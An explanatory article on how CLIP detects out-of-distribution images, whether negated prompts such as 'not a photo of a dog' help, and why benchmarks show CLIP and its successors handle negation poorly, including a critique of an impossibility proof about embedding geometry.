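# Negation prompts in CLIP out-of-distribution detection, and whether CLIP understands "not"

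## How does CLIP reject an unfamiliar image, and why add the word "not"?

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network from OpenAI that measures how well a text fits an image. People often use it as a classifier by giving it a list of class names, from which it picks the one that best fits a photo. It always picks one, even when the photo shows something that is not on the list. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of catching such photos. Images that do belong to one of the listed classes are called in-distribution (ID).

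CLIP takes text as input, so a detector could compare a photo with both "a photo of a dog" and "not a photo of a dog", and reject the photo when the negated text fits better. Several groups have built detectors on this idea. But CLIP handles negation badly in tests, so it is unclear what causes the detectors' gains.

### Two encoders and a list of names

CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which turn their inputs into vectors of several hundred numbers in the same space. The similarity between an image and a text is the cosine of the angle between their vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the two encoders on 400 million captioned images from the internet. Each training step used a batch of 32,768 image-caption pairs,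 raising the similarity of the true pairs and lowering that of every mismatched pair. This trained CLIP to match pictures with the captions they came with, rather than to judge whether a sentence is true of a picture.

CLIP classifies images using this same matching. The user puts each class name into a template such as "A photo of a {label}.", the text encoder turns each prompt into a vector, and CLIP predicts the class whose vector is most similar to the image's. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no labelled training images for the task. The template helps because captions on the internet are rarely single words. Radford and colleagues gained 1.3% in accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photos, by using the full sentence instead of the bare name. Their best model reached 76.2% on that dataset.

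A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities. If $s_c$ is the similarity between the image and the prompt for class $c$, and there are $K$ classes, then

$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. A small temperature exaggerates differences between similarities, and a large one flattens them. CLIP adjusted its own temperature during training, from a starting value of 0.07, under a cap that stopped it from multiplying similarities by more than 100. That cap corresponds to a temperature of 0.01.

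An image is "unfamiliar", or out-of-distribution (OOD), if it belongs to none of the classes listed for the task, even if CLIP saw similar images in training. If the list is dog, cat and car, a wolf is OOD, although CLIP's training data no doubt included many wolves. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai et al., 2022) defines OOD this way. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection and Beyond in Vision Language Model Era* (Miyai, Yang et al., 2024) adopts the same definition because CLIP's knowledge is so broad that the older one, an image unlike the training data, no longer describes the task.

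### The MCM score

Ming and colleagues also proposed what has become the standard baseline, maximum concept matching (MCM). The score is simply the largest softmax probability over the known class names:

$$S_{\text{MCM}}(x) = \max_{c} \frac{e^{s_c(x)/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{s_j(x)/\tau}}$$

The detector accepts image $x$ as ID if the score reaches a threshold and rejects it otherwise. The user sets the threshold so that most ID images, typically 95%, pass. The detector needs no training, and the user doesn't have to guess what the unknown images will show.

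The highest similarity could be used without a softmax, since it already measures how well the best class fits. Lee, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Analysis of VLM-based OOD Detection*, confirm that it tends to be lower for OOD images, because they are less likely to match any of the known prompts strongly. But the scores for OOD and familiar images overlap a good deal. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K, Ming and colleagues found that the raw maximum let through 69.08% of OOD images at the usual threshold, compared with 42.74% for the softmax at a temperature of 1.

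Their explanation is that an OOD image tends to be about equally similar to all the class prompts, while an ID image has one that stands out. At a temperature of 1 the softmax picks up exactly this. Cosine similarities in CLIP differ by a few tenths at most, and over such a small range the score is approximately

$$S_{\text{MCM}} \approx \frac{1}{K}\left(1 + s_{\max} - \bar{s}\right)$$

where $\bar{s}$ is the average similarity over all classes. So the score tracks the gap between the best class and the average class. Ming and colleagues also proved that, if the similarities of OOD images are even enough, the softmax lets through no more OOD images than the raw maximum does, provided the temperature is above a certain bound. For a test with 100 classes they estimated the bound at about 0.65, which is why a temperature of 1 qualifies.

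### A wolf among dogs, cats and cars

Suppose the known classes are dog, cat and car, and three photos arrive. All the similarities below are invented for illustration.

| Photo | "dog" | "cat" | "car" | MCM, temperature 1 | MCM, temperature 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.367 | 0.99999 |
| Wolf | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.359 | 0.9997 |
| Brick wall | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.336 | 0.576 |

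With three classes, the score cannot fall below 1/3, or about 0.333. The brick wall scores just above that minimum, so a threshold of 0.35 would reject it but accept the wolf. Raising the threshold to 0.365 would reject the wolf, but also any dog photo slightly less typical than this one.

Changing the temperature does not help. At 0.01, the dog and the wolf both score close to 1, with the dog at 0.99999 and the wolf at 0.9997. A threshold could in principle separate them, but at such a low temperature the score depends almost entirely on the gap between the best class and the runner-up. That gap is large for both images, at 0.12 for the dog and 0.08 for the wolf.

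The score compares the known classes only with one another. For a photo of a wolf, "dog" scores much higher than "cat" or "car" because neither of those is a plausible name for a wolf. The MCM score is high when one class fits much better than the others on the list, even if that class does not fit well.

### How researchers measure rejection

Papers in this area commonly report two metrics, FPR95 and AUROC. FPR95 is the false positive rate, with ID as the positive class, when the threshold accepts 95% of ID images. It is the share of OOD images that the detector wrongly accepts, so lower is better. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image. It is 50% for guessing and 100% for a perfect detector. AUROC summarises performance across all thresholds, while FPR95 measures it at one demanding threshold,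 so a detector with an AUROC above 90% can still accept a large share of OOD images.

The usual test comes from *MOS* (Huang and Li, 2021). It uses the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K as ID and takes OOD images from four other collections: iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (scenes), and Textures (surface patterns). For the first three, Huang and Li hand-picked categories they judged to be absent from ImageNet-1K. The table gives Ming and colleagues' results for MCM on CLIP-B/16, a mid-sized version of CLIP that most later papers also use.

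| OOD collection | Content | Images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist | 110 kinds of plant | 10,000 | 30.91% | 94.61% |
| SUN | 50 nature scenes, such as forest and iceberg | 10,000 | 37.59% | 92.57% |
| Places | 50 scene categories | 10,000 | 44.69% | 89.77% |
| Textures | textural patterns | 5,640 | 57.77% | 86.11% |
| Average | | | 42.74% | 90.77% |

These figures need some care, because some of the OOD test images contain objects from ImageNet-1K classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, checked 400 random images from each of a dozen test collections and found such objects in 59.5% of the Places images, 25.6% of Textures and 2.5% of the iNaturalist plants. Some categories overlap, such as "hayfield" in Places and "hay" in ImageNet-1K. In other cases the object is incidental, such as a zebra in a picture labelled "striped". A detector that recognises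 the zebra and accepts the image is marked wrong. On Places, a flawless detector would have an FPR95 above 50%, worse than MCM's 44.69%, so small differences between detectors on that collection mean little.

The images in the four collections are also easier to reject than the wolf. Miyai and colleagues point out that the collections' content is far in meaning from the ImageNet classes. Forests and striped surfaces, for example, are more like the brick wall than the wolf.

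How well MCM handles real look-alikes depends heavily on the length of the class list. Ming and colleagues tested it with ten ImageNet classes as ID and twenty similar ones as OOD, including dog against wolf, and MCM did very well, with an FPR95 of 5.00%. With a short list, then, CLIP often does better than the invented similarities above suggest. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports much worse results for MCM with all 1,000 ImageNet classes as ID and "near-OOD" images, which resemble those classes. The FPR95 was 79.02% and the AUROC was 60.11%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

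The hardest case so far comes from ImageNet. *Fi-ImageNet-1k* (Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues, 2026) collects 655 ImageNet validation images that carry one of the 1,000 labels but show something else, such as a Denison barb (a freshwater fish) labelled "electric ray". Human checkers had already mistaken these images for known classes. With CLIP-B/16, the best of seven scores that use only the known class names, including MCM, accepted 87.0% of them as known at the 95% threshold.

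### What "not a dog" would add

*CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes the same weakness geometrically. Existing scores catch OOD images that are far from every known class. But OOD images that are close to one known class and far from the rest get a high score, and Wang's group considers these more common. The group therefore gave CLIP a way to say "no" to a particular class.

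MCM compares how well an image matches "dog" with how well it matches "cat" and "car". A negated prompt would let the detector compare "a photo of a dog" with "not a photo of a dog", so the comparison would concern only the class in doubt. If the wolf photo were more similar to the negated text, and the dog photo more similar to the plain one, the detector could reject the wolf no matter how badly "cat" and "car" fit. The user would need only the known class names, which are always available, and wouldn't have to list "wolf" or anything else that might turn up.

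All this presupposes that the text encoder gives the negated sentence a suitable vector. Even if it does, one negated sentence is not enough to reject an image. An image is OOD only if "not $c$" holds for every known class $c$:

$$x \text{ is OOD} \iff \text{not } c_1(x) \text{ and not } c_2(x) \text{ and } \dots \text{ and not } c_K(x)$$

For the three classes of the example this gives:

| Photo | "not a dog" | "not a cat" | "not a car" | Verdict |
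|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | false | true | true | ID |
| Car | true | true | false | ID |
| Wolf | true | true | true | OOD |

"Not a dog" is true of the wolf, but also of the car, which the detector should accept. Because it is true of most images, it carries little information about any of them. Wang and colleagues call such a text and image "matched yet unrelated", meaning that the text is true of the image but has nothing to do with it.

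Longer lists make this worse. With 1,000 known classes, a photo of a single known object makes 999 of the negated sentences true, and an OOD photo makes all 1,000 true. Averaging over them would make the difference hard to detect. A detector has to find the one sentence that might be false, and the natural candidate is the negation of the best-matching class. For the wolf, that means testing "not a dog" and ignoring "not a cat" and "not a car". This works as long as CLIP ranks the correct class first when the photo shows a known object.

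A detector without any text can use the same logic. In MOS, which is a method as well as the source of the benchmark, Huang and Li sorted the ImageNet classes into eight groups, such as animals, plants and artifacts, and trained an image classifier with an extra category, "others", in each group. An image counts as OOD only if "others" gets a high probability in every group, so the score uses the lowest of the "others" probabilities. The classifier learned "none of these" from examples, because every training photo of a plant also served as an example of "others" for the animal group. A negated prompt is supposed to get the same result from the meaning of a word such as "not".

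### Three things called "negative"

The word "negative" causes a good deal of confusion in this field, because authors apply it to texts that work in quite different ways.

A *negated phrase* is a phrase in ordinary words that includes a negation, such as "not a photo of a dog" or "a photo without a dog". Whether it works depends on how the text encoder handles "not" or "without".

A *learned negative prompt* has trained vectors in place of some or all of the prompt words. The technique comes from prompt learning, in which researchers keep CLIP's encoders fixed and adjust the input vectors by gradient descent to improve performance on a task. The detectors LSN and NegPrompt learn prompts that are meant to express the absence of a class. CLIPN, which trains a second text encoder on negated captions, uses both handwritten and learned versions of "no". The learned vectors need not correspond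 to any English word, so separate evidence is needed to show that they mean "not", as their designers intend.

A *negative label* is a noun from outside the known classes, and it contains no negation. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, introduced the best-known version, NegLabel, which takes a vast number of such words from existing word databases. The score is the share of the total similarity that goes to the known names:

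$$S_{\text{NegLabel}}(x) = \frac{\sum_{\text{known } c} e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{\text{known } c} e^{s_c/\tau} + \sum_{\text{negative } m} e^{s_m/\tau}}$$

In the example, suppose "wolf" is the only negative label and, again with invented numbers, its similarity is 0.34 to the wolf photo and 0.27 to the dog photo. At a temperature of 0.01, the wolf photo's score drops to about 0.02, while the dog photo's stays above 0.99. The detector now rejects the wolf photo because "wolf" matches it better than "dog" does. Since a wolf is not a dog, evidence for "wolf" is also evidence for "not a dog", and CLIP only has to match a noun to a picture, which is what it does best. However, somebody has to supply the right noun. NegLabel might well miss "wolf" because, as Rozumnyi and colleagues explain, it keeps the words that are least similar to the known class names, and "wolf" is close to "dog".

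*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups CLIPN, LSN and NegPrompt as methods that learn prompts with a "no/not" logic, and separates them from methods that search for OOD class names, such as NegLabel. The related-work section of *CLASP* (Islam, Panambur and colleagues, 2026) describes NegLabel as adding "negative or unknown concepts", and CLIPN and NegPrompt as learning "negative or negation-aware textual representations". It uses "negative" for both kinds of method, but only the second kind involves negation.

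## What does CLIP do when a prompt says "not"?

A detector that tests "not a photo of a dog" needs CLIP to match this text to a wolf better than to a dog. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) found the opposite in a similar comparison in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Negative Prompts*, where CLIP matched "not a photo of a cat" to a photo of a cat better than to a photo of a tiger. Because of results like this, their detector, LSN, learns its negative prompts.

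### Adding "not" to one option or to both

Nie and colleagues also gave CLIP one photo and two texts at a time, and recorded how the softmax divided the probability between the texts. They then added "not" to one or both texts and repeated the test. In the table, "dog" is short for "a photo of a dog", and so on.

| The photo shows | Options | Without "not" | "Not" added to | With "not" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
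| an elephant | elephant / dog | 1.00 / 0.00 | both | 1.00 / 0.00 |
| a cat | cat / elephant | 1.00 / 0.00 | both | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| a house | house / car | 1.00 / 0.00 | both | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| a girl | girl / dog | 0.99 / 0.01 | both | 0.94 / 0.06 |
| neither option | dog / cat | 0.71 / 0.29 | cat | 0.34 / 0.66 |
| neither option | dog / cat | 0.69 / 0.31 | cat | 0.24 / 0.76 |
| neither option | car / plane | 0.81 / 0.19 | plane | 0.38 / 0.62 |
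| neither option | dog / elephant | 0.98 / 0.02 | elephant | 0.44 / 0.56 |

For the elephant photo, CLIP gives practically all the probability to "not a photo of an elephant", which is false, rather than "not a photo of a dog", which is true. It picks the text that names the object, with or without "not". When neither text names the object, adding "not" makes a big difference. For the first such photo, CLIP gives "a photo of a cat" a probability of 0.29 against "a photo of a dog", but it gives "not a photo of a cat" 0.66. Here CLIP favors the true text, since the photo doesn't show a cat.

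A simple rule would produce both results: "not" adds a small amount to the similarity, whatever comes after it. If both texts contain "not", the additions cancel out and the object name decides. If only one text contains it, the addition can tip a close contest. The softmax reveals how small the amount is, because two options with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ differ in similarity by

$$s_1 - s_2 = \tau \ln\frac{p_1}{p_2}$$

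At CLIP's usual temperature of 0.01, that first photo's similarity to "dog" was 0.009 higher than to "cat" and 0.007 lower than to "not cat". So "not" raised the similarity by about 0.016. In the other three photos of this kind, it added between 0.02 and 0.04. By comparison, the right object name added at least 0.05 for the elephant.

This rule is only approximate and is based on a handful of photos. For the photo of the girl, adding "not" to both texts shifted the probability slightly in the right direction, from 0.01 to 0.06 for the true statement.

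### Why choosing "not" may not be rejection

Nie's group ran a larger test on the four usual OOD datasets. For each image, CLIP had to choose between "a photo of a [class]" and "not a photo of a [class]", with class names from ImageNet-1K. It tended to choose the negated text in all four datasets.

This could be correct rejection or a mere preference for "not". Apart from the overlaps between these collections and ImageNet, the images belong to none of the classes, so the negated text is almost always true. A model that always chose "not" without using the image would therefore get a nearly perfect score, as would a model that followed the simple rule above. To distinguish rejection from a preference for "not", the test would also need photos that do show the class, where choosing "not" is a mistake.

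Two negation benchmarks, CREPE-Negate and CC-Neg, have the opposite flaw. *Know "No" Better* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that they treat every caption with a negation as false, so a model that never receives the image can beat CLIP by avoiding negated captions. A fair test has to include both captions that negate something in the photo, which are false, and captions that negate something that could plausibly have been there but isn't, which are true. *Omni-NegCLIP* (Xu, 2026) distinguishes these two cases and reports that CLIP does poorly on both.

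Park and colleagues tested both cases using CelebA, a collection of face photos with labels for 40 attributes. For each attribute, CLIP had to choose between a text that affirms it, such as "a photo of a person wearing glasses", and the same text with "not" added. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of CLIP's accuracy on faces that have the attribute and its accuracy on faces that lack it. Always choosing "not" would therefore score 50%, the same as guessing. A large version of CLIP, ViT-L/14, averaged 60.8%.

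If "not" added the same amount for every photo, CLIP would give the same answer for every face and would also score 50%. It scores 60.8%, so the effect of the word depends somewhat on the image, and in the right direction. It is less clear how much of the shortfall from 100% is due to negation. Park's group compares the 60.8% with the same model's 73.4% when choosing among the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That comparison is rough, because CelebA's attributes include "attractive" and "pointy nose", which CLIP may judge poorly even without a negation.

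### NegBench

Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025) tested CLIP on a much larger scale in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*. Their benchmark, NegBench, has 79,239 examples in 18 task variations, drawn from photos, videos, chest X-rays and generated images. For photos with object labels, the negated objects are ones that often appear alongside the objects in the photo, so their absence is worth mentioning. A language model reworded many of the captions to vary the phrasing.

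One of the two main tasks is retrieval, in which CLIP searches a large collection for the image that matches a caption. The caption also mentions something absent from the image. For example, one caption describes people making pies in a kitchen and adds that there is no fork. The metric is recall@5, the share of captions for which the right image is among the five best matches. On COCO, a collection of everyday photos, CLIP's recall@5 fell from 54.8% with the original captions to 48.0% with the negated ones. Two CLIP models trained on other data lost 7.7 and 7.6 points.

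The losses were larger on pairs of generated images that differ by a single object. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP with extra training on sentence structure, lost 23.0 points there, and CoN-CLIP, which had extra training on negated captions, lost 18.0.

The drop on COCO is weak evidence about negation, because most of CLIP's errors there come from retrieving the wrong scene. In *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models*, Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) note that NegBench accepts only one image per caption, although several may fit. They instead asked a multimodal language model whether each image that CLIP ranked first fitted the caption apart from the negation, and whether it contained the negated object. The image fitted the rest of the caption in 47.2% of cases, and in 40.3% it also lacked the negated object. They also wrote 900 shorter queries, such as one for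 a supermarket with a shopping cart but no cashier. CLIP's first image met both conditions for 44.9% of these.

NegBench's multiple-choice task isolates negation better. CLIP receives a photo and four statements, only one of which is true. Some statements affirm an object, some deny one, and some do both ("This image includes A but not B"). Guessing would score 25%. Alhamoud and colleagues compared five CLIP models of the same size. Most scored at or slightly above 25%, and the best result was 39%, by the original CLIP on COCO. Neither NegCLIP nor CoN-CLIP improved on the original.

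An appendix to the NegBench paper lists lower totals, including 16.27% for CLIP on COCO. But *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reran the test and got 39.3%, which agrees with the main text. It also splits the results by the type of statement that was correct. VOC2007 is another collection of everyday photos.

| The correct statement | COCO | VOC2007 |
|---|---|---|
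| affirms what is there | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| affirms one object and denies another | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| only denies an object | 6.8% | 3.3% |
| All questions | 39.3% | 38.7% |

Alhamoud's group found the same contrast on VOC2007, with 82% on affirmative questions and 3% on negated ones.

### Worse than guessing

Random guessing on a four-way question would score about 25%, so a score of 3% means CLIP must be choosing wrong answers systematically. An example from NegBench suggests how. The photo shows a motorbike and no people. The correct statement is "There is no person in this image", and one of the false statements is "This image does not feature a motorbike". A model that matches object names to the image will score this false statement above the correct one, because it names something in the photo and the correct one doesn't.

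CLIP treats "no dog" much like "dog", a tendency Alhamoud and colleagues call affirmation bias. Pokhrel and colleagues confirmed it by replacing each photo with an unrelated one, which should make any model do worse. On questions where the correct answer states only that an object is absent, accuracy instead rose from 6.8% to 17.6% on COCO and from 3.3% to 16.4% on VOC2007. It rose because the original photos had steered CLIP towards false statements.

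Alhamoud's group also found that most CLIP models choose purely negative statements too often. This resembles the preference for "not" in Nie's counts, but affirmation bias alone could explain it. In two thirds of the questions, no purely affirmative statement is true, so a model that matches the names of visible objects will often choose a false denial, such as the one about the motorbike.

Even so, CLIP does not ignore negation entirely. If a photo shows a person, then "a person is present" and "no person is present" name the same visible object, and a model that ignored "no" could hardly tell them apart. CLIP chooses the correct affirmative statement far more than half the time. Some correct statements name two visible objects, which helps CLIP choose them, but "no" probably also lowers a statement's similarity to the photo when the object is in view. In Nie's photos, "not" raised similarity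 when the object was absent. The wordings differ, but these results suggest that negation has a weak effect in the right direction, which the object's name easily outweighs.

The chest X-ray test removes the influence of the name because both options in its negation task name the same condition. The model chooses between "This image shows Lung Opacity" and "This image does not show Lung Opacity". In the control task, it chooses between two different conditions, such as lung opacity and atelectasis (a collapsed lung). Two medical models of the CLIP type were much less accurate on the negation task than on the control task, BioMedCLIP by 15.8 points and CONCH by 33.2 points. CONCH was designed for microscope images of tissue, so its result is weaker evidence about models that doctors might use to read X-rays.

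### Larger and newer models

Alhamoud and colleagues tested three sizes of CLIP, with 86, 307 and 632 million parameters, and found that the larger ones were no better at the multiple-choice task. Two newer models, SigLIP and AIMV2, were no better either, although both are stronger than CLIP on many other tasks.

The same holds for SigLIP 2, Google's 2025 successor to SigLIP. *Know-Thy-Not* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, October 2026) reports results for three sizes of it alongside older models and introduces a retrieval test, COCO-Confusion. A typical query is "a car is present but no traffic light", and every image in the collection shows a car, some with a traffic light and some without. The metric is mean average precision (mAP), which is 100% if all the images without a traffic light rank above all those with one. The table shows some of the results. Its CLIP models are open reproductions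 trained on different data from OpenAI's. The "ordinary retrieval" column gives recall@5 on COCO captions without added negation.

| Model | Ordinary retrieval | COCO questions | VOC2007 questions | COCO-Confusion (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | 65.3% | 24.4% | 27.2% | 63.2% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 | 73.2% | 30.2% | 31.9% | 62.0% |
| EVA-02 ViT-L/14 | 70.9% | 31.5% | 31.9% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP ViT-B/16 | 72.3% | 28.8% | 31.1% | 62.3% |
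| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/32 | 73.2% | 27.1% | 27.3% | 61.8% |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 77.1% | 25.2% | 24.1% | 61.1% |
| SigLIP 2 So400m | 78.0% | 23.9% | 23.8% | 61.5% |

The largest SigLIP 2 model is the best at ordinary retrieval and the worst on both sets of negation questions. Pokhrel's group tested two SigLIP 2 models in November 2026 and got almost the same figures, between 24.5% and 27.2%.

A model can score near 25% overall, the level of guessing, even when it is not guessing. In Pokhrel's tests, an open CLIP ViT-B/32 scored 24.8% on the COCO questions overall, but 44.5% when the correct statement was affirmative and 14.0% when it was purely negative. OpenAI's CLIP shows the same pattern.

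COCO-Confusion tests whether a model given "no traffic light" rejects images that contain one or just ignores the phrase. Kim and colleagues point out that ignoring it is often good enough in an ordinary collection, because few images with a car also have a traffic light, but in COCO-Confusion only rejection helps. Unmodified models all scored between 61% and 64%, whatever their size. For the car query, the largest SigLIP 2 model's five highest-ranked images all contained a traffic light.

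The same difficulty also applies to a detector, which needs CLIP to give a dog photo a lower similarity to "not a photo of a dog" because it shows a dog. If the word "dog" merely had no effect, the prompt would stop favouring dogs but would not favour wolves over them.

### How much "not" changes

CLIP does somewhat better when both choices name the same object, so the name cannot mislead it. One part of the VALSE benchmark offers two sentences about an object, one saying it is there and the other saying it is not. Park and colleagues found that CLIP ViT-B/32 chose correctly 71.0% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The larger versions did worse, with the lowest at 64.6%.

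Pokhrel's group built a benchmark, NegRefCOCOg, with 440 descriptions that contain a negation. For each one, CLIP chooses between two parts of a photo that show the same kind of object, such as two refrigerators of which only one "is not open". The four versions of CLIP they tested scored between 57.1% and 58.6%. CLIP scored 61.0% on descriptions that negate an object's presence, but only 51.8% on those that negate an action, barely above guessing.

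The text encoder registers the word despite the low scores. Sammani and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the encoder's internal activations, and it distinguished negated captions from plain ones with at least 99% accuracy. The word also shifts CLIP's output similarity scores by a few hundredths in Nie's examples, which is enough to change which of two texts scores higher when their scores are close.

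CLIP reacts to "not", but it does not use the word to reverse the meaning of what follows. If it did, the photo that best fits "a photo of a dog" would be among the worst fits for "not a photo of a dog". Instead, naming an object that is visible in an image usually still raises the image's similarity to the prompt, even with "not" in front of the name.

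## Why does CLIP fail at "not"?

Researchers have proposed three explanations. CLIP may have learned too little about negation from its training captions. The geometry of its vector space may make negation impossible to represent, whatever the captions contain. Or the text encoder may represent "not" correctly, but too weakly to affect the similarity score. If the first explanation is right, training on better captions should make prompts like "not a photo of a dog" work in a detector, whereas no amount of training would help if the second is right.

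### What the training captions contain

OpenAI has not released CLIP's training data, so Park and colleagues counted negations in LAION-400M, a public collection that researchers use to train open versions of CLIP. Negations appear in 2.91 million of its 414 million captions (0.70%), and negation words make up only 0.08% of all words.

Negation is rare at this rate, but a batch of 32,768 captions, the size OpenAI used, would still contain about 230 captions with a negation. The larger problem is that the negation often has nothing to do with the picture. Park's group gives examples such as a recipe for ribs with the promise "You will NOT fail", and instructions for changing a car battery without losing the settings. People seldom mention what is missing from a picture when they caption it.

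### Why ignoring "not" costs so little

CLIP's training loss shows why it could do well without learning the word. In a batch of $N$ pairs, let $s_{ij}$ be the similarity between image $i$ and caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}/\tau}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_{ij}/\tau}}$$

which approaches zero once the image's own caption beats all the others by a wide margin. The same loss also runs the other way, from each caption to all the images.

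If the text encoder ignores word order and small words, it treats "a dog on the grass" as an unordered bag containing "dog" and "grass". This is enough to distinguish the caption from the others in the batch unless one has the same main words and a different meaning, such as "a dog not on the grass". Sammani and colleagues point out that such pairs rarely appear in the same batch, so a bag-of-words strategy is enough for a low loss. Even when a pair does appear, the penalty is tiny. The two captions get the same vector, so the model can at best split the probability for each of the two images evenly between them, for a loss of $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ per image. Averaged over the batch of 32,768, the two images add $2 \times 0.69 / 32{,}768$, or about 0.00004.

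CLIP would learn even less from a bare "not a photo of a dog", the kind of text a detector uses, because contrastive training rewards words that help to pick one image out of thousands, and this negation is true of almost every image. Suppose that 3% of the images in a batch of 32,768 show a dog. For the caption "a photo of a dog", a model that recognises dogs can narrow the candidates to about 983. If it spreads its probability evenly over those, the caption's loss falls by $\ln(1/0.03) \approx 3.5$. For "not a photo of a dog", a model that understands the negation perfectly still has about 31,785 candidates, and the loss falls by only $\ln(1/0.97) \approx 0.03$.

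CLIP's rankings fit this account. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (Alshehri, Yang and colleagues, 2026) ranked COCO photos by their similarity to a query, changed one small word and ranked them again. Swapping "and" for "or" gave a rank correlation of 0.94, where 1 means an identical order. Changing "a X" to "no X", where X is an object name, also gave 0.94, and a trivial rewording gave 0.95. The account would also explain why larger and newer models are no better at negation, since they too learn mostly from captions that describe what is visible.

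### Is there room for "not" in the space?

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, argue that the cause is more fundamental than the training data. They set out to prove that no arrangement of image and text vectors can represent both basic image content and negation. If they are right, retraining or fine-tuning CLIP would not fix the problem.

An earlier impossibility proof in *On the Potential of CLIP for Compositional Logical Reasoning* (Brody, 2023) relies on a very strict definition, under which each image must have a similarity of exactly 1 to every description that is true of it and −1 to every basic description that is false. CLIP cannot meet this requirement for both a photo of a dog and a cat together and a photo of a dog alone. The first photo would need the same vector as "dog" and the same vector as "cat", so the two words would share one vector. The second photo's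 vector would then have to point both along that vector and directly away from it. But a detector doesn't need such extreme values, because it only needs the true text to score higher than the false one.

Kang's group asks for no more than higher and lower. The proof takes place in a simplified world of $M$ concepts that never overlap, each with one image and one text. Let $\mathbf{i}(x)$ be the image vector for concept $x$, $\mathbf{t}(x)$ its text vector and $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)$ the vector for "not $x$". For any other concepts $v$ and $y$, the proof requires three inequalities:

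| Inequality | Example |
|---|---|
| $\mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x) > \mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x)$ | "Not a dog" fits a cat photo better than a dog photo. |
| $\mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg x) > \mathbf{i}(v)\cdot\mathbf{t}(x)$ | A cat photo fits "not a dog" better than "a dog". |
| $\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y) > \mathbf{t}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$ | "Not a dog" and "not a cat" are more alike than "a dog" and "a cat", because many images satisfy both negations. |

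The vectors for the $M$ concepts spread out as evenly as possible, and each concept's image and text vectors point in the same direction. Every pair of different concepts then has the same similarity, $-1/(M-1)$, and the $M$ vectors add up to zero. With three concepts, the vectors lie in a plane at 120° to each other.

To place "not $x$", the proof looks for the vector $\mathbf{t}$ of length 1 that is as similar as possible to all the other images and as dissimilar as possible to the image of $x$. The quantity to maximise is

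$$\sum_{v \neq x} \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}(v) - \mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}(x) = \mathbf{t}\cdot\Big(\sum_{\text{all } v} \mathbf{i}(v) - 2\,\mathbf{i}(x)\Big) = -2\,\mathbf{t}\cdot\mathbf{i}(x)$$

because the sum over all the concepts is zero. This is largest when $\mathbf{t}$ points directly away from the image of $x$, so the best vector is $\mathbf{t}(\neg x) = -\mathbf{i}(x)$. It satisfies both inequalities that involve images. But reversing two vectors leaves the angle between them unchanged:

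$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y) = \mathbf{i}(x)\cdot\mathbf{i}(y) = -\frac{1}{M-1} = \mathbf{t}(x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(y)$$

"Not a dog" and "not a cat" are therefore exactly as similar as "a dog" and "a cat", when they should be more similar. Kang and colleagues conclude from this that the embedding space cannot represent negation.

### A gap in the proof

The reversed vector gives the widest margin between the dog photo and the others, but the inequalities do not ask for the widest margin, and other vectors satisfy them too. Take a direction $\mathbf{u}$ at right angles to all the image vectors, and give every negated text a share of it:

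$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x) = -a\,\mathbf{i}(x) + b\,\mathbf{u}, \qquad a^2 + b^2 = 1, \quad 0 < a < 1$$

Such a direction always exists here, because $M$ evenly spread vectors take up only $M-1$ dimensions and the proof assumes at least $M$. The shared component has no effect on an image's similarity to a negated text. It only makes the negated texts more alike, since now

$$\mathbf{t}(\neg x)\cdot\mathbf{t}(\neg y) = -\frac{a^2}{M-1} + b^2$$

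which is greater than $-1/(M-1)$ for every $a$ below 1. Here are the similarities for three concepts (dog, cat and car), with $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.8$:

| Pair | Reversed vector | With shared component |
|---|---|---|
| "not a dog" and the dog photo | −1.00 | −0.60 |
| "not a dog" and the cat photo | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| "a dog" and the cat photo | −0.50 | −0.50 |
| "a dog" and "a cat" | −0.50 | −0.50 |
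| "not a dog" and "not a cat" | −0.50 | 0.46 |

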